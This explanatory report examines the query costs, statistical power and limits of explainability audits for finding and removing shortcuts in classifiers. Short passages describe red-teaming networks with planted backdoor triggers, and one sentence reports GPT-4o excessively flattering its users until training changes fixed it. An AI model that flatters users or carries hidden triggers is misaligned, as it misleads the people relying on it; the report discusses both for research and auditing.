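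More queries reduce this kind of error but not every kind. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's error on two datasets was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500. Two other methods had lower error with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The error measure favours those two methods because they satisfy a constraint that LIME doesn't impose, which is also why extra samples could not help LIME.

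### Getting more from each query

Choosing the altered copies deliberately can save queries. Chugh and colleagues start with ten random copies and fit a linear formula. They then generate 1,000 candidates, query the network on the ten that should most reduce the uncertainty in the coefficients, and repeat. They give priority to candidates close to the original input. They needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the precision that BayesLIME, an earlier method of this type, had after 500. Matching its consistency between runs usually took only 60 to 240.

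However, choosing the copies also takes time. On one dataset, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for ordinary LIME. The method is therefore worthwhile only when each query is slow or expensive, as queries to a large language model often are.

Prompts are difficult to analyze because they have so many parts. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about ten altered copies per feature, or about 10,000 model runs for a 1,000-word prompt. It proposes increasing the number of copies only logarithmically, on the grounds that words in a text depend on their context and so don't need to be tested as if they were unrelated.

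Access to the network's internals can save much more time. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much an occlusion map would change if training had produced slightly different weights. They repeated the analysis on 100 variants of the network, which took 7,400 evaluations and 27.7 seconds per recording. When they varied only the last layer, their program could reuse the results from the earlier layers, which cut the time to about 0.11 seconds. The faster version misses any variation in those earlier layers.

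Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, decide how much effort to spend on an input before explaining it. They first estimate how uncertain the model is about that input, for example by running it 50 times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. An analyst can then reserve the expensive method for uncertain inputs and use a cheap one for the rest. If she doesn't need an explanation for every input, she can skip the uncertain ones, because their explanations tend to be unreliable. The cost of skipping, relative to explaining everything, is:

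q = m/d + (1 − ν)

Here m is the number of queries needed to estimate uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation, and ν is the share of inputs skipped. With m = 50, ν = 0.5 and d = 5,000, as in LIME, q is 0.51, so the number of queries falls by almost half.

Mikriukov and colleagues measured the effect of skipping by adding noise to the inputs and checking whether LIME still ranked the features in a similar order. With half of the inputs skipped, the average rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.69 on bean data and from 0.75 to 0.81 on rice data, but fell from 0.75 to 0.73 on wine data.

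Neither use of the method is well suited to finding shortcuts. A network that has learned to rely on a hospital tag will probably be confident whenever the tag is present, so the tagged images would get the explanation that takes less computation. Skipping uncertain inputs could also remove the cases in which the shortcut fails.

### How many inputs to test

For paired edits, the analyst can calculate how many pairs she needs. The usual formula for McNemar's test is:

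n = [ z₁·√p + z₂·√(p − s²) ]² / s²

Here, p is the share of discordant pairs, and s is the smallest net shift the analyst wants to detect. The significance threshold determines z₁, which is 1.96 for the conventional 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose that 14% of the pairs are discordant, as in the invented loan audit, and that the auditor wants to detect a shift of 3 points. For one feature, she needs [1.96 × 0.374 + 0.84 × 0.373]² / 0.0009, or about 1,200 pairs. If she tests 100 features with the Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 3.48 and she needs about 2,900 pairs for each feature. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

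| Discordant pairs | Shift to detect | Pairs for one feature | Pairs per feature when testing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3 points | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 3 points | 430 | 1,030 |
| 14% | 1 point | 11,000 | 26,200 |

Correcting for tests of 100 features multiplies the required sample by about 2.4, while detecting a shift one third as large multiplies it by nine. The auditor can estimate the share of discordant pairs beforehand from a small trial. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to calculate the sample size in G*Power, a free program. G*Power uses an exact version of the test, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact conditional version needs more pairs than the ordinary one. The difference matters mainly in small samples.

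Small samples are hard to avoid when the question concerns a subgroup. With 200 pairs, 14% of them discordant, a test of one feature can reliably detect only shifts of about 7 percentage points or more. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable difference for each group size. Ferrara compares groups of people instead of paired edits, but small samples limit both kinds of test. Below a certain size, in what Ferrara calls the "no-power zone", the sample is too small to show whether the model is fair, so finding no significant difference is not evidence of equal treatment.

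### What a large audit cost

For 100 features with 2,900 pairs each, the auditor needs 580,000 decisions from the model. The automatic search by Arcuschin and colleagues shows what work on this scale costs. For three tasks and seven models, they made 3.9 million requests and paid $5,043 at January 2026 prices, with half-price batch processing for many of the requests:

| Step | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
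| Proposing features | 90 | $1 |
| Writing the edited inputs | 982,852 | $1,247 |
| Checking the quality of the edits | 55,600 | $111 |
| Getting decisions on the edited inputs | 2,289,956 | $3,512 |
| Checking which features the models normally cite | 449,400 | $108 |
| Everything else | 122,849 | $65 |

Running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, almost 50 times the $31 it cost to run Gemma 3 12B.

Early stopping reduced the number of pairs tested per feature by about 40%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the search would have cost about $7,500 without early stopping, so it saved one third of the total. The saving is smaller than 40% because early stopping mainly reduces the cost of getting decisions, which is only part of the budget.

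The 52 effects that the search flagged cost $97 each, or about $163 if overlapping effects count only once. Neither figure is a basis for predicting what the next audit will find. When the researchers tested 281 features on Gemma 2 9B, they reported only one effect, a preference for loans that were small relative to the applicant's income. That is an ordinary lending criterion, and the effect's p-value of 0.001 doesn't meet their corrected threshold.

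For a new dataset of 1,000 inputs and 100 features, they expect to pay $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested. These sums are modest, but 1,000 pairs may be too few to detect a typical effect. If 14% of the pairs are discordant, a test of that size can reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more, and the average effect in their search was 3.4 points.

### Why human work is hard to predict

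Proposing the features was the cheapest step in the search, at $1.19, but it determined what the search could find. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that no human or model has proposed. Spending more on queries makes the test of each proposed feature more sensitive but doesn't add new features to test.

When an engineer already suspects a visible cue, the work may take an afternoon. She uses a short program to paste the hospital tag into a few thousand radiographs, runs the classifier and counts the predictions that change. If the cue is harder to edit, she spends most of her time on the edits. Removing a chest drain convincingly requires an image generator and someone who can judge whether the lung still looks the same. Even the automatic search needed people to check its automatic judges, and the $5,043 doesn't include their time or the time spent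 designing and programming the search.

A diffuse cue takes longer to analyse because no single edit removes it. For example, the signs of which hospital took an X-ray may be spread across the whole image. The engineer would have to work out what differed between the hospitals' images besides the tag, perhaps contrast, cropping or the patient's position, and find a way to change each one separately.

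If the cue is unknown, the search has no natural stopping point. A list of 100 features can always grow, and those features also form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that might matter only in combination. Testing them all would take far more queries, and correcting for multiple tests would require more inputs for each test.

An engineer who finds no effect can't be sure that she should stop, either. The network may ignore the feature, or the test may have had too few pairs to detect the effect, which she can check with the sample-size formula. But she may also never have tried the right change, and no calculation on the results can rule that out. With the either-or classifier, for example, she could erase the tag from 10,000 images that also have a border without changing a single decision.

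In practice, the search ends when time or money runs out. An engineer who stops for that reason should list the changes she tried and the smallest shift each test could reliably detect, so that others know what the clean result rules out.

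## Whether the analysis finds faults nobody suspected

An engineer can test a feature she suspects with a few thousand paired edits. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, because she first has to notice something worth testing. People often cite two cases as evidence that explanations of a network's outputs can help reveal such faults. In one, a wolf classifier relied on snow, and in the other, a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. Only the horse classifier's fault was unsuspected, and the method that found it didn't work by changing inputs.

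### The wolf and the horse

Ribeiro and colleagues made the wolf classifier faulty on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the image had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had misidentified a husky on snow and a wolf that was not on snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

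LIME clearly helped, although the study had no comparison group that only looked at the pictures twice. LIME works by changing inputs, but Ribeiro and colleagues reported no separate edit, such as pasting snow behind a husky. They had little need for one because they had created the fault themselves.

In another experiment, closer to a real search, they asked people without machine-learning expertise to choose between two text classifiers after reading explanations of a few predictions. One classifier had learned from the original newsgroup messages, and the other from a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate set of texts about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants were good at picking the classifier that worked better on the separate texts. Their task was easier than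 the engineer's, though, because they had two classifiers to compare and the misleading features were readable words.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the horse classifier, which was trained on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the collection. The tag stood out in heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the model's layers and divides it among the pixels.

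Changing the input then confirmed the finding. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

This classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. A neural network trained for the same task did not rely on the tag, although the two scored almost the same on horses (80.5 and 81.6 out of 100). Such faults are called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it.

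The neural network had a different fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes. They had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with a program called SpRAy, which shrinks the heat maps and groups similar ones, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The analysis did find an unsuspected fault in a neural network, but it required access to the internals, automatic sorting and a changed input.

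### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested more systematically whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In the training data, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class only.

They separated faulty networks from sound ones with the spurious score, which counts the predictions that flip when someone adds the shortcut to the input. They therefore used input changes to measure the effect of a known shortcut, and tested whether other kinds of explanation would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it.

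Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based heat maps, concept scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They didn't test occlusion, LIME or Shapley values.

They compared heat maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for bone age:

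| Comparison | Tag: three gradient methods | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: three gradient methods | Blur: Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: faulty network's map against an ideal map of the shortcut | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: faulty against sound network, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: faulty against sound network, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

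The three gradient methods are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop is a variant that changes how the gradient passes back through the network.

A high number in the top row is good, because it means that the map highlights the shortcut. All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well and the blur badly. A high number in the other two rows is bad, because it means that a faulty network's maps look like a sound network's. If they look alike on ordinary images, an engineer who has only those images will see nothing wrong. If they look alike on tagged images, she can't tell whether the network uses the tag.

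The middle row is hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.35 means that the faulty and sound networks had quite different maps. That difference may not help the engineer, because two sound networks may also have different maps, and she has only one network and doesn't know what its maps should look like. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps didn't reveal the unknown shortcuts. That is plausible, but these numbers alone don't establish it.

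To compute a concept score, the user names a feature and collects images that have it. A program then finds a **concept direction**, a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks the feature's presence. The score measures how sensitive the output for a class is to movement in that direction. The method detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the scores for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

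An automatic version cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name the shortcut. But it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the researchers tried, and it didn't work for the stripe or the blur.

The rankings of training images had a similar limitation. If the network was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged test image had tags, but the user had to choose a tagged test image to see this.

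The chance of finding a shortcut therefore depends heavily on how common it is. If 2% of images have a tag and the engineer looks at heat maps for 20 random images, there is a 67% chance that none of those images has a tag. The copyright tag was in about 20% of the horse pictures, so someone looking at ten of them would have had only an 11% chance of missing it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

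Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
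|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received a warning, only those with concept scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, no group clearly rejected it. The explanations had some effect, since people without a warning gave the faulty network a 4 when they saw only predictions and a 3 when they also saw an explanation. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound network a 3.

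Most of the participants (99) had little or no familiarity with machine learning, while 30 were researchers in the field and 21 were practitioners. Experienced engineers might do better, although the researchers who missed the padding in their own heat maps were experts.

### Evidence on occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

The 2022 results may not apply to methods that hide parts of the input, but other experiments have tested such methods. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. The researchers compared the heat maps from 15 methods with a reference map that credited only the background, weighted by the scores each method gave that background without an animal. On the same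 similarity index, LIME scored 0.88, KernelSHAP 0.78 and the plain gradient 0.83. By this measure, LIME and KernelSHAP can highlight a shortcut that researchers already know about.

They also ran a study with 54 people, but only with gradient methods. Most participants who saw the faulty network's heat maps said the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Some of them still recommended the network, and the median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method.

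Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a weakness in the bird and dog test. A network trained on those pictures could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone or both. This is another case of the either-or problem. A network that can use the background may also use the animal, so a map that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong.

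Zhou and colleagues, who include LIME's co-inventor Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore made sure that their networks had to use the shortcut. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves were useless as clues. Then they altered the images with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring part of the image or shifting its colours. A network could reach high accuracy only by detecting the alteration. They measured the share of the attribution that fell in the altered region F:

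share(F) = (total of |score| over the pixels in F) / (total of |score| over all pixels)

For a network that was almost always right, the share of attribution in the relevant region should be close to 100%. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley methods, did best of the five methods tested, which included LIME. On average, it put 69% of the attribution in that region, which covered 40% of the image. An even spread would have put 40% there, so SHAP found a real signal, but an engineer who didn't know where to look would also see plenty of highlighting elsewhere.

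SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, but engineers most need help with the less visible ones. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, which is a problem if a network predicts "healthy" because there is no tag. A program that only hides parts of the input can easily hide a tag but can't add a missing one.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on a model's internal features and also found a difference between insertions and removals. SHAP identified the features affected by an inserted change with an AUC of 0.79, but for removals its AUC was 0.52, close to guessing.

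In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a network, such as a small smiley face that made it answer "bullfrog". They gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger and measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's location. Most methods struggled to beat a program that just highlights edges. Only occlusion consistently did better, while LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values had a modest advantage.

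However, occlusion ranked sixth of eight methods in *AttributionLab* (2023), which used an artificial task where the relevant pixels were known by design. LIME ranked first. The insertion test, a common way to grade heat maps, produced a ranking almost unrelated to the true one (a correlation of 0.02).

These experiments suggest that hiding parts of an image can locate a visible shortcut in it, though results vary by task. None of them tested whether people could use occlusion or Shapley values to find an unknown shortcut in a neural network, so the 2022 study did not show that these methods fail. But nothing in the results suggests that the methods avoid the main difficulty in that study, which is that someone must choose an image containing the shortcut.

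### A signal that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the 2022 study was too pessimistic, because its similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. In their toy test, the measures barely distinguished ideal heat maps from pure noise, which makes them poor evidence that real explanations fail. The known-shortcut measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for noise, and the cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for noise.

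Their alternative is to train a second program to read the explanations. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes. A classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to say whether explanations from the remaining 60 networks came from a faulty network. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 50%. Across three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), the scores were:

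| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the heat map came from an image that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the fault in those maps.

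This shows that heat maps can contain information about a fault that people don't notice, but not that anyone can use this information to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled, half of which had exactly the shortcut it would be tested on. An engineer who could prepare such a training set would already know what to look for, and could paste the stripe into some images and count how many predictions flip. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and check whether it recognises one that relies on stripes.

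The classifier may also have detected a side effect. If a network can recognise one shape by its stripe, training does less to make it learn what the shape looks like, and this might change its heat maps generally. The difference could serve as a warning, but the engineer wouldn't know from it which feature to remove.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Adebayo and colleagues found that people didn't reliably notice the fault, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a program with labelled examples could detect it. SpRAy is perhaps a more practical use of the same idea, because it groups heat maps without examples of faulty networks.

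### False alarms and the dead salmon

A search for unknown faults can also flag features that the network doesn't use. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some attribution methods are more prone to this than others. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the heat maps often highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of the tag of 0.76 for sound networks and 0.71 for faulty ones. An engineer could not have used these maps to tell which networks relied on the tag.

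One possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges and high contrast, and some heat maps highlight such details whatever the network has learned. In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from a group of methods that modify the backward pass hardly depended on the network's higher layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for interpreting AI produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this mistake to one from a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

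One of its experiments used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT also worked, and the trained model's result was not significantly better at any layer. An untrained network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

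The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. The analyst chooses a statistic T that measures how strong the finding is, calculates it for the real network and then for B comparison networks. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of comparison networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

Suppose 30% of the attribution in the engineer's heat maps falls on the hospital tag. If none of 20 comparison networks reaches 30%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of them do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding could easily be a false alarm.

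The choice of comparison networks matters more than the formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several kinds, including networks with random weights and networks trained on shuffled labels. Networks trained on X-rays without tags would be a better comparison for testing whether a classifier relies on a tag. Even a trained network that doesn't rely on the tag may highlight it more than a random network does, so a difference from random networks isn't enough to show reliance. But training 20 networks on X-rays without tags takes far more work than randomising weights, and the engineer may not have suitable data.

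The paper also gives a way to describe what an explanation is for. The analyst specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D( the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts )

D measures the difference between the two answers. If several explanations are equally good, the analyst should report all of them. For the either-or classifier, if every available X-ray has both a tag and a border or has neither, then "it uses the tag", "it uses the border" and "either is enough" all predict the output perfectly. Editing an image so that only the tag remains rules out the border explanation, and leaving only the border rules out the tag explanation.

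Paired edits are less exposed to the salmon problem than heat maps. If pasting a tag into an image changes the output, the network does respond to that edit, even if it is untrained. To show that the network had learned to use tags in particular, the engineer would still need to compare the tag's effect with that of random patches.

These precautions reduce false alarms, but they don't help the engineer think of the right feature. The paper says its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, in which researchers generate hypotheses rather than test them.

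### Looking beyond the available images

Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have found previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases. They think one reason is that most tools need a dataset, and a dataset can reveal only the features it contains. If no available X-ray has a tag, no heat map of those X-rays can highlight one. Using a language model to suggest features to test avoids this limit, but only for the features it suggests.

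Feature synthesis works in the opposite direction from occlusion. The program starts with a wrong answer, such as "bullfrog", and adjusts an artificial image or patch until the network gives that answer. A person then looks at the result and tries to work out what the network is responding to. Most of these methods need access to the network's internals.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones on 12 planted triggers. The triggers were small pictures, visual styles such as wood grain, or ordinary objects. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network classify it as a cicada. The best existing method made its changes inside an image generator, which helps the resulting patches resemble real things. They concluded that synthesis achieves more than heat maps while using less information, but still has much room for improvement.

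The test was also easier than a real search, because the programs were given the wrong answer to aim for. In a real search, an engineer would have to try each of the 1,000 possible answers. Planted triggers also tend to have unusually strong effects. The small pictures and styles worked 82 to 100% of the time, although the ordinary objects worked only 31 to 43%.

Before analysing the real network, an engineer can find out what her methods are likely to miss. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are guaranteed to use known features. For the pneumonia classifier, she could train one network to rely on a hospital tag, another on a scanner border and a third on a slight change of contrast, then give them to a colleague who doesn't know which features she chose. If the colleague finds the tag and the border but not the contrast, she can't be confident that the same methods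 would detect a reliance on contrast in the real classifier.

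## Why finding a bias does not remove it, and why removal can cost accuracy

Suppose the engineer has found that her pneumonia classifier responds to the hospital tag. Pasting in tags and drawing heat maps did not change the classifier's weights, so it will give the same outputs as before. To repair it, she needs information that the analysis doesn't provide.

### What the finding leaves open

Finding that the output rises when the tag is present doesn't identify the weights behind the effect, and the weights that respond to the tag may also help the network recognise ribs or pacemakers. Even access to the network's internals may not be enough to correct its errors. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes could read the right answer from a language model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the methods tested for correcting the model as it ran did not reliably make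 it answer correctly.

The finding also doesn't show what the network would use instead of the tag. If the engineer erases the tag from every image without retraining the classifier, a classifier that relies only on the tag will call every patient healthy. If she retrains it on images without the tag, it will learn whatever else predicts the diagnosis, which could be the diseased area of the lung or the scanner border. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that tests after a repair usually check only the known shortcut, so a switch to another one can go unnoticed.

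Another approach is to penalise the network during training for relying on the named shortcut. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that such penalties worked when the shortcut was weakly correlated with useful features that nobody had named, but not when the correlation was strong. One common penalty, which favours formulas with few features, even put all the weight on the shortcut, because it could replace two unnamed features.

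The engineer also cannot learn from the training data which features the network should have used. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply different answers about which feature will still work elsewhere. In the local radiographs, the tag may be the better predictor, and the engineer can rule it out only with medical knowledge.

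Critics object that post-hoc analysis describes an existing network but doesn't tell anyone how to build a better one. The reply is that a description is enough to start with. Once an engineer has found a bad case, she can train the network on more cases like it, then repeat the analysis to check whether the fault has gone. This is reasonable, but it may not work, because she can't reliably predict what the network will learn from the extra cases.

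Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, rejects the view that the field is "merely analysis" and lists improvements that came from it, such as the better ImageNet classifier that Zeiler and Fergus found with their own attribution method. But Potts concedes that safety gains have mostly come from other work. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and traced the causes by informal analysis. OpenAI fixed this by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). As far as the public knows, nobody identified particular weights as the cause.

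Sometimes an explanation leads directly to a fix. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of concept bottleneck networks, which first predict features that experts have named and then base their answer on those features. An expert who sees a wrong feature can correct it, which changes the answer. In one study of knee X-rays, such corrections significantly improved performance. However, experts have to choose and label the features before training, and these features often don't carry over to other tasks. The pneumonia classifier has no layer of named features, so experts can't correct it this way.

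*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, uses the term "translation gap" for the distance between what people want from a model and the changes to its mechanics that would achieve it. It warns that repairs based on explanations can break the model's behaviour elsewhere. A diagnosis can still be useful without a repair. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts any decision people would not have made without the insight, and a hospital's decision not to buy the classifier would qualify.

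### Why a good repair can look like damage

Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia and that the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of local cases. Elsewhere it matches in only half of them, which is no better than guessing. The visible lesion, meaning the diseased area in the lung, gives the right answer in 85% of cases everywhere. These numbers are invented, but they show what a successful repair does to the scores:

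| The classifier follows | Accuracy at the local hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The tag | 95% | 50% |
| The lesion | 85% | 85% |
| Change after the repair | −10 points | +35 points |

If the engineer tests both versions on 1,000 held-out local images, the old one makes 50 mistakes and the repaired one makes 150. A developer who saw only this test would probably reject the repair.

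Ordinary training would not produce the repaired version, because that version fits the local data less well. If the two clues err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by ln( a / (1 − a) ), where a is its accuracy, and add the weights. The tag's weight is 2.9 and the lesion's is 1.7, so the best local rule follows the tag whenever the two disagree. It therefore makes the same decisions as a classifier that uses only the tag, and with these two clues, more local data would not change that.

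Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. If a share q of its patients come from outside the local hospital, a classifier that follows the tag is right in 95 − 45q percent of cases, and one that follows the lesion is right in 85%. The repair therefore raises average accuracy once q exceeds about 22%. If only the local hospital uses the classifier and the tag remains as predictive there, the repair lowers average accuracy. The engineer might still want it for the sake of the patients whose tags are misleading.

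### Three ways to lose accuracy

The engineer in this example lost 10 points by deliberately giving up predictive information. The tag did improve predictions at the local hospital, so a classifier that ignores it necessarily loses that benefit.

An imprecise repair can also damage abilities she wanted to keep, which is called **collateral damage**. If she suppresses the part of the network that detects the tag, and that part also helps detect small bright objects in the lungs, the network will get worse at finding those objects.

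Another avoidable loss of accuracy comes from having too little data for the repair. The tag disagrees with the diagnosis in only 50 of 1,000 local images. If the engineer retrains mainly on those 50, the network may learn their peculiarities instead of what lesions look like. Collecting more images in which the two disagree would reduce this risk.

Suppose that the repaired classifier scores 78% both at home and elsewhere. If the repair had switched it perfectly from the tag to the lesion, it would have scored 85%. Ignoring the tag therefore accounts for 10 of the 17 points lost at home, and the other 7 were lost because the repair damaged other things the network had learned or because there was too little data. In practice, the engineer wouldn't know the 85% figure and could easily attribute the whole loss to ignoring the tag.

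### Removing a feature that adds no information

One might expect that removing a shortcut costs nothing if the shortcut contains no information beyond the proper features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that it can still increase the error. They study linear formulas under assumptions that exclude the obvious explanations:

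- The proper features z determine the right answer y exactly, with no noise.
- The proper features also determine the shortcut s, so s adds no information.
- Removing s leaves the proper features intact.
- There are fewer training examples than features, so many formulas fit the data perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

In their example, the true function is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Without the shortcut, the fitting formula with the smallest sum of squared weights is 2z₁, whose sum is 4. With the shortcut, z₁ + s also fits and its sum is only 2, so training selects it. Substituting the definition of s gives 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

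The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. The formula without the shortcut gives both a weight of zero. The formula with the shortcut in effect borrows their weights from s, which happens to be right for z₂ and badly wrong for z₃:

| New case z | Right answer | Prediction with the shortcut | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

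If one group of people varies mainly in z₂ and another mainly in z₃, removing the shortcut hurts the first group and helps the second. The effect on a group depends on whether the shortcut's relation to the answer in the training data also holds for the features that vary in that group but didn't vary in training, so the correlation between the shortcut and the answer is not enough to predict it. Balancing the data, so that the tag is equally common among ill and healthy patients, doesn't determine the effect either. However, Khani and Liang prove that if the shortcut can change arbitrarily while everything else stays the same, the formula without it always has the lower worst-case error.

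They found the same pattern in small neural networks. One network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. It received the photograph and a separate entry recording whether the person wore earrings, and removing the shortcut meant withholding that entry. With 1,000 labelled photographs for training, the accuracies were:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings entry | Without it |
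|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by one point, but the changes for individual groups ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 26.

Khani and Liang hid identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese" from a classifier of toxic online comments. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Labelling errors may explain part of the 40-point fall, because annotators had marked some harmless comments, such as "username is gay", as toxic.

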